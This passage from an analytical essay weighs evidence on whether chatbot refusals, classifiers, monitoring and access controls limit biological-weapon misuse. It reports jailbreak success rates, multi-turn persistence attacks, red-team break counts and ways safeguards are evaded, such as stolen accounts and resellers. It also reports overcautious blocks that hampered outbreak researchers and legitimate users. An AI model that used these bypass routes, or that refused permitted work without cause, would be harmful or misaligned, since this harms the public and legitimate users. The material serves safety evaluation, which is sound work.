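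After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them. The paper's abstract gives this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer (correct answers divided by wrong ones). Accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to roughly 12% to 27% accuracy with models. Even the low end is a large improvement, though most answers were still wrong.

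Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered. On one virology test, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on that test.

Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the novices weren't getting the most out of the models. Novices who trusted the best model would often have scored higher, but in a real project they would have no answer key and so couldn't be sure when to trust it.

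In the longest task, a virology design problem, people with models did no better than people without them. Both groups had received the research paper the task was based on, so models may help novices mostly by finding and explaining the right source. However, the researchers also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions.

### What the 89.6% figure measures

The study's most alarming finding for refusal training is that safeguards hindered few participants. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants with models "reported little difficulty" obtaining sensitive information, but the main text states only that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty.

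The evidence supports only the weaker claim, that participants rarely reported trouble with safeguards. After each task, they wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone. The suggested questions asked when a model had been unhelpful or frustrating, but none mentioned safeguards. A language model then read the notes and labelled 10.4% of them as describing a struggle with refusals or safety filters. The headline figure is the remaining 89.6%. Someone who got a refusal, switched to another model and didn't mention it would count as having had no difficulty.

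The labels also seem noisy. A separate label, "LLM refusal", was applied to 25% of participants with models and 22% of those without, even though the second group had no model that could refuse them. The percentages in that table for participants with models all match whole-number counts out of 77, although only 57 people took part. Some people must have been counted more than once, perhaps for different sets of tasks.

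A bigger problem is that the tasks were benchmark questions. A question about why a laboratory procedure failed looks like something a student or technician would ask, and a well-trained model should usually answer it. The lack of refusals is therefore weak evidence of how the same models would treat a request for a weapon. The long virology problem came closer to such a request, and when Zhang and colleagues gave it directly to four models, two refused most or all of the prompts.

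Zhang and colleagues' evidence suggests that harmless-looking questions can teach a novice a good deal, as they did in GAO's tests of attack planning. It doesn't establish their conclusion that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use.

They also suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter people better than refusals, since a refusal prompts a determined user to look elsewhere while a wrong answer wastes his time. The study wasn't designed to test this idea. A model that deliberately gave wrong answers to suspicious biology questions would also mislead honest scientists, who would have no way of knowing the answers were wrong.

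### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A person can answer questions about laboratory work and still be unable to do it. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether models help novices do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

The 153 participants had almost no experience with the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological sciences. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. They received safety training but no instructions on how to do the tasks. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

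The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so, compared with five of the 76 without.

| | Written tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours per task | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks |
| Success without models | About 5% | 6.6% |
| Success with models | Just over 17% | 5.2% |
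| Safeguards | On | Safety classifiers off |

Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that some of the models also had their biosecurity safeguards removed for the experiment. The trial therefore can't show how well refusals work. It estimates how much the models help when they do answer, which is the help that refusals could prevent.

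Unguarded models had no detectable effect on the main measure, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial one. Its planners had expected about 19% of people to finish without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The confidence interval for the completion rate with models runs from a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate.

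Other results suggest that the models helped a little. With models, 69% of people kept cells alive and growing, against 55% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

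The setting was in some ways easier than a real attack, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock and no reason to hide their work. In other ways it was harder, because they couldn't study the subject at home or continue after eight weeks, as a determined novice could.

### Why the bench gave a different answer

Specialists write benchmark questions and include the relevant facts. A novice whose experiment has failed must work out what to ask, may not know which details matter, and would struggle to notice if the model were wrong. In one task, people with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without them, but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often made mistakes.

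Some skills are also hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show how to hold something or what healthy cells look like. The models could interpret photographs, but 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded one. Over the eight weeks, the people with models came to see them as less useful, while the people without models became more convinced that they were missing out.

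These explanations don't fully account for the result. If knowledge and manual skill were independent hurdles, better knowledge should have raised the completion rate in proportion, however few people had the skill. One possible reason it didn't is that the people careful and patient enough to finish could also find what they needed online. With only nine finishers, though, chance is an equally good explanation.

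RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues that the need for hands-on knowledge is a weaker barrier than many safety assessments assume. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical work to build a bomb, and finds that three AI models from 2024 could describe the elements of such projects in words. The case shows that a motivated person can learn difficult practical skills, but building a bomb is different from making a virus, and one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed. The laboratory trial is better evidence of what a typical novice can do, though, as RAND's example shows, an attacker may not be typical.

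Both novice studies used models that are now well over a year old, and models have improved a lot since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommends studying the whole chain from materials and facilities to specialised skills, not only the information a model can provide. The trial covers more of that chain than a written test does, but it leaves out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which an attacker would have to do in secret.

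### Persistent questions about weapons

Researchers at Cisco tested what happens when somebody keeps asking a chatbot about weapons, which neither study did. They steered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini into giving information about biological weapons within five turns, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, said that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user.

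The same article gives success rates of 8% to 88% across 15 models, and its headline attaches the 88% to biological weapons. The figures match those in *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a much broader test that Cisco had published in May 2026. Conley and Chang attacked 15 commercial models on subjects ranging from profanity and hate speech to murder. The 88% is the overall rate for one model, a version of Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning mode off, so it isn't a success rate for questions about biological weapons.

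A reliable figure for biology would be hard to get from a test of this design, because most subjects got only about five attacks per model. A model that gave in to 30% of such attacks would still have a 17% chance of resisting all five.

Conley and Chang counted an attack as successful if it achieved the attacker's objective, as Cisco's evaluation process defined it. They used the existing labels from this process without rechecking them, and they don't say how much of the labelling people did and how much was automatic. They caution that the result is not "an absolute ground-truth harm rate". Getting a model to say something forbidden is also much easier than getting it to give instructions that a novice could follow in a laboratory.

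The test is more useful for measuring how much persistence helps an attacker. GPT-5.4 complied with 2.7% of single requests but with 24.7% of attacks spread over a conversation. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 2.2% to 11.2%. Amazon's Nova models, however, resisted long conversations better than single requests. Conley and Chang tested the models without the extra filters that a finished product may have, and they used different prompts for the single requests and the conversations.

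Some ordinary users have asked for this kind of help too. The Wall Street Journal found that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make and use poisons and biological weapons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). The Next Web reports that the requests began after OpenAI upgraded the model in the summer of 2025. Experts in biology and terrorism who read some of the conversations thought the answers were dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned the accounts.

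Most of these people were probably curious or testing the new model. Any who were serious already had the answers by the time they were banned.

Stricter refusals have a downside here as well. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. A refusal that slows the response to an outbreak could lead to deaths, and it affects far more people than there are would-be attackers.

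### What past attackers could do

Few people have ever used biological or chemical weapons outside a war, and those who did have varied greatly in skill and resources.

- Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI suspected of posting the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, was a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory. If he did it, he already had more expertise than almost any chatbot user and wouldn't have needed one.
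- The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and members with scientific training. Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, but its biological weapons aren't known to have killed anyone.
- In Cologne in 2018, German police arrested a jihadist who had made the poison ricin and planned to use it with a small explosive. He comes closer to the determined novice, and he managed to produce a poison without a modern chatbot. But ricin isn't contagious, so the attack could have killed only people near it.

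None of these attackers was a novice who made a contagious virus. The usual explanation is that making one is technically difficult, and that few people try partly for that reason. If so, an AI model that made it easier could increase both the number of attempts and the share that succeed, as Righetti assumes. But the record would look much the same if hardly anyone wanted to start an epidemic, and in that case better AI models would add less risk.

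Aum kept working on its weapons for years despite repeated failures, so an afternoon of refusals from a chatbot wouldn't have made it give up. Money and persistence still weren't enough to make its biological weapons work. Technical help at the right moment might have made a difference, which is why a model's refusals would need to hold against people who have plenty of time.

Attackers also tend to choose simpler methods. Righetti cites an estimate that the September 11 attacks, which killed almost 3,000 people, cost al-Qaeda about $900,000 in today's money, less than a sixtieth of what Aum spent on its weapons. A person who can't get help with a virus may therefore turn to a gun or a bomb. He may still kill people, but far fewer than a successful epidemic would, so the refusal still has most of its benefit.

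### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

Because there are so few cases, estimates of the risk rely on judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 successful general forecasters. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, report that the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

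The experts also considered a future in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, their median estimates were:

| Scenario | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make the virus | 1.25% |
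| The same, with safeguards on AI and compulsory screening by DNA suppliers | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last scenario would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but they combine several measures. Developers protect their models against jailbreaks and keep the parameters of the most advanced ones private, while the law makes companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. Ordinary refusal training, which people can often get past, is much weaker than the jailbreak protection and doesn't provide the other two measures. The 0.4% estimate therefore assumes several barriers, including DNA screening, which applies whatever a chatbot tells the user.

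The experts' record as forecasters is mixed. Most of them thought AI wouldn't match the team of virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the annual risk had reached 1.5% by then. Yet when the institute asked another panel a similar question before the results of Active Site's trial came out, the median answer was still 0.3%.

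Parry and colleagues report that the second panel, of 77 experts and superforecasters, gave a median prediction that 27% of novices with models would complete the core laboratory tasks, five times the actual share. The virologists were the least accurate, at 40%. So people who know the field well have underestimated how quickly models would pass written tests and overestimated how much those models would help a beginner in the laboratory.

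After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents said it would rise to a median of 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and only 5% without.

These sources aren't fully independent of one another. Righetti worked on the risk model, the laboratory trial and the first survey. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, which would presumably welcome a finding that models add little danger. The funders had no authority over how the trial was designed or run, however. The disagreement among individual forecasters is a more serious limitation. In the second panel's first survey, a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%,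 a 200-fold gap.

The assumption that advanced models stay private may not last, either. If an open-weight model became able to coach a novice through making a virus, users could easily remove its refusals, and only the checks on DNA orders would remain of the safeguards the experts had in mind.

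## What classifiers, account checks and restricted access add to training

The biosecurity experts who expected safeguards to remove most of the added risk were assuming much better protection against jailbreaks than refusal training provides. Developers try to add that protection with classifiers, monitoring, account checks and limits on who can use a model.

### Whom the safeguards have to stop

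Developers have said whom they worry about, at least for the worst harms. Anthropic says its ASL-3 standard, the stricter set of safeguards it introduced in May 2025, mainly addresses chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with "relatively modest resources and expertise". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

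The other two leading developers have set similar thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set the High level for biology at a model that could help novices with a basic technical background create known threats. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covered help to people with low to medium resources. These definitions mostly describe determined novices, whom refusal training handles worst, and none describes a casual misuser.

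Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would probably need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or longer, because the work takes months. The company therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, especially ones that don't make the answers worse. It admits that it could be wrong, and that someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone.

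Anthropic relies mainly on training for some of its weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Its reasoning draws partly on a trial in which people had two days to write a plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25%, those who also had an unguarded Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with an unguarded Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic gave models like Opus 4 the stricter safeguards and left Sonnet 4 without them, because it believes the weaker models would contribute little catastrophic risk even if attackers had full access. So it accepts training alone where the answers wouldn't help much even if the refusals failed. The cut-off is a judgement, since people with Sonnet 4 still scored well above those with only the internet.

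### Classifiers

Refusal training gives an attacker one obstacle, the model itself, and a classifier adds a second. If the two failed independently, their bypass rates would multiply, so an attacker who got past the model 20% of the time and the classifier 5% of the time would get past both 1% of the time. In practice the failures overlap, because an attacker can keep adjusting one jailbreak until it beats both.

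*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic paper, describes a system in which one classifier checks the request and another checks the answer as the model writes it, and can stop it partway. On a set of machine-written jailbreaks, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to under 5%. The classifiers also refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased computation by 23%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic made the system stronger while greatly reducing the compute it needs. Anthropic began judging each answer together with its request, because an answer can look innocent without the request. It then split the work into two stages. In the final version, the first check needs very little compute because it uses calculations the protected model has already done, and it passes about 5.5% of traffic to a better classifier.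 The first check can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

Anthropic tested each version by paying hackers to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A break counted as serious if a hacker got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model would give.

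| Version | Serious breaks | Attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (oldest = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Answer judged with its request | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| The same, in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost clearly fell, but the gain in strength from the first version to the last is less certain than the table suggests. If the last version had been no stronger than the first, the hackers would have found between three and four serious breaks on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The versions also protected different models, and the questions and payments changed.

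The hackers spent roughly 1,700 hours attacking the final version. They got past it in a serious way only once, which took 30 hours, and none of them found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. They hadn't found such a jailbreak for the two-stage version either, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found one, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As with GPT-Red, a defence that seems strong against one set of attackers can fail against a better one.

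Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse, because the attacker has to disguise both the request and the response. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on difficult science questions with four answer choices, where blind guessing would get 25% right. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but it got 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that could evade the older classifiers. The gap between the two attacks is worrying because someone may find a third that reduces accuracy less.

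Classifiers mainly affect a determined novice with no talent for jailbreaking by stopping him from copying someone else's jailbreak. Anthropic says that anyone can find jailbreaks online that get past the refusals of most models without classifiers. That may overstate the weakness of the newest models, since copied jailbreaks almost never worked in Franco's tests and failed on all four chatbots that GAO tested. For models with the classifiers, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak between May 2025 and February 2026, though it had expected one to be available on up to one day in five. However, it took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that its paid hackers and outside testers reported privately.

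### What it costs an expert to get through

Britain's AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its specialists need to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team, gives the times as ten minutes and seven hours in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The institute has eventually defeated the safeguards of every system it has tested.

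Davies also reports that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Classifiers probably account for much of that gap, because developers have concentrated them on biology. A classifier lowers the bypass rate only for the subjects it covers. Anthropic says that its cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud and scams without malware, so somebody who wants a convincing scam message may face few safeguards beyond refusal training.

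More capable models aren't automatically better defended. In Davies's data, capability accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), and he attributes improvements in that resistance to deliberate engineering.

In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. This doesn't show a decline from seven hours, because the subject and the model were different. The September system card for Fable 5.1 doesn't give a time in hours, but it reports that Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category.

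Seven hours is little time for someone prepared to work for months, if he has the institute's skills. A novice would have to hire somebody, but Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, while the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has less than $30,000 for his whole project. A jailbreaker who only wants money would therefore do better to report the discovery to Anthropic. He could try to sell it to several buyers, but each sale would raise the chance that Anthropic, which pays firms to watch criminal markets, would find out. This reasoning doesn't apply to a jailbreaker who shares the novice's cause.

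### Monitoring across conversations

A classifier that runs while the user waits has to be fast. Offline monitoring, which checks conversations afterwards, can use slower and more accurate models and look for patterns across many conversations. It could in principle detect when someone has pieced together a plan from acceptable answers, the way GAO's investigators did.

Monitoring happens after the user has his answers, so it mainly changes his chance of being caught, which matters most for long projects. If a company has a 5% chance each day of noticing a misuser and cutting him off, someone who needs one day has a 95% chance of finishing, while someone who needs 60 days has about a 5% chance. Monitoring therefore works best on people with lasting motivation, whom refusals are less likely to deter than people who quickly lose interest.

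There is little evidence that companies can do this well. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said it planned to use more powerful offline classifiers to find attempted and successful jailbreaks. By February 2026 it had given this work lower priority for chemical and biological weapons, because it hadn't found the results "actionable enough". In July 2026 it still listed offline monitoring among its cybersecurity safeguards.

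Monitoring also reduces privacy for people who aren't misusing the model, because a company can only check conversations it keeps. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic keeps all traffic on those two models for 30 days and that customers can't opt out. Forrester warns business customers that safety monitoring is now closely tied to potential government access. A hospital or law firm may reasonably decide it can't use the models on those terms.

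### Account bans and identity checks

A ban limits how many times someone can try. In the earlier example of an attacker with a 0.1% chance per attempt, 1,000 attempts give him a 63% chance of success. If the company closes his account after 50, his chance is 5%. But if he can open ten accounts, it rises to 39%. How much a ban helps therefore depends on how hard it is to get another account, which for a free chatbot may require only a new email address. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first.

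Account bans may make the classifiers harder to beat than the hacking results imply. Anthropic's hackers averaged more than a hundred attempts an hour on the final version, using accounts the company had set up for them. An ordinary customer who sent that many questions about biological weapons should attract attention quickly. To avoid a ban, he would have to use many accounts or work more slowly, and either would add to the 30 hours.

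An identity check makes a ban harder to escape, since a person can't easily get a second passport. It also gives the company some evidence of who is asking, unlike a typed claim of permission. Having to give his real name might deter a casual misuser more than the refusal does, much as the warnings about police deterred visitors to Prichard's fake pornography site.

A stolen account, like the one in the ShinyHunters case, defeats both measures because the identity on file belongs to someone else. Resellers such as Kriminal.ai cause a similar problem by putting many customers behind a few accounts. Closing those accounts cuts off all the customers, but the provider never learns who they were and can't stop them from following the reseller to another model. Anthropic pays for searches of criminal markets for stolen keys, particularly those of organisations it has exempted from its classifiers.

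### One model with two sets of safeguards

Identity checks become more useful when verified users can get something anonymous users can't. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use it.

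Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable's classifiers block most biology research and high-risk hacking work, such as writing code to exploit a flaw. Older models answer the blocked requests instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

This arrangement lowers the bypass rate by letting Anthropic block requests it would otherwise have to allow. Because authorised security tests look much like real attacks, Anthropic chose to block both on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust. It also blocks a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

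Restricting access to Mythos also keeps the substitution rate down. If anyone could buy it, everyone Fable blocked would have an equally capable alternative from the same company.

The older models that Fable falls back on limit the damage when an attack works. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post about Fable 5.1, reports that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests came from the fallback model. The attackers got harmful answers, but from an older model than the one they were targeting. This limits the damage most when the task needs the newest model's skill.

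A single jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that when the model returned in July 2026, it had a new classifier that blocked that technique more than 99% of the time. That is a good result against a known attack, but it doesn't establish how well the classifier would block one that nobody at Anthropic had seen.

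### What legitimate users lose

Because Fable and Mythos share a model, the difference between their scores measures how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work done by typing commands into a computer, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1. paddo notes that the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. When Fable 5 came back in July, some users thought Anthropic had made the model worse, until outside tests showed that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

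Anthropic has reduced the number of blocked requests several times. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If this biology reduction came on top of the August cut, biology researchers now meet fewer than a tenth as many blocks as when Fable 5 launched.

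Pogorelec reports Anthropic's claim that the newer safeguards are just as robust. That is possible if nearly all the blocks Anthropic dropped were mistakes, which would also mean the company spent months refusing many honest researchers for no benefit. Outsiders would need to attack the old and new safeguards under the same conditions to check the claim.

### Who gets the unguarded version

Every exemption from the classifiers gives attackers another way around them. In February 2026, Anthropic said that one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 users without the biology classifiers, and that a few hundred other people had exemptions. It would also serve anyone with the right US security clearance on isolated government networks, and millions of people hold such clearances. Since November 2025, it has exempted individual employees of large organisations who need it, rather than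 the whole organisation.

Checks like these are good at excluding novices, who have no laboratory or employer to vouch for them, but much worse at excluding a professional who turns to crime. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters case, would have passed almost any test of legitimate need. Experts like him have less to gain from a chatbot, though, so occasionally admitting a malicious one may do less harm than it seems, at least until models can help experts do things they couldn't do before.

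Anthropic made a less excusable mistake in its own operations. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biology classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 contractors had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They outnumbered the life sciences exemptions by about five to one. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic admitted in its August risk report that many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even CB-1 attackers, the people with basic technical training whom the safeguards are meant to stop.

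### Downloaded models

None of these layers works on a model that someone runs privately. The user can leave out the classifier, nobody else sees the conversation, and there is no account to close. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones through jailbreaking alone, without any retraining.

Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks rates their severity partly by how far they take an attacker beyond the tools he already has. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner can detect Log4Shell.

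The same will happen to much of what Fable now blocks. Once an open-weight model can do a task equally well, blocking it on Fable will mainly stop people who don't look elsewhere, while security researchers and biologists will still lose as much time to the blocks.
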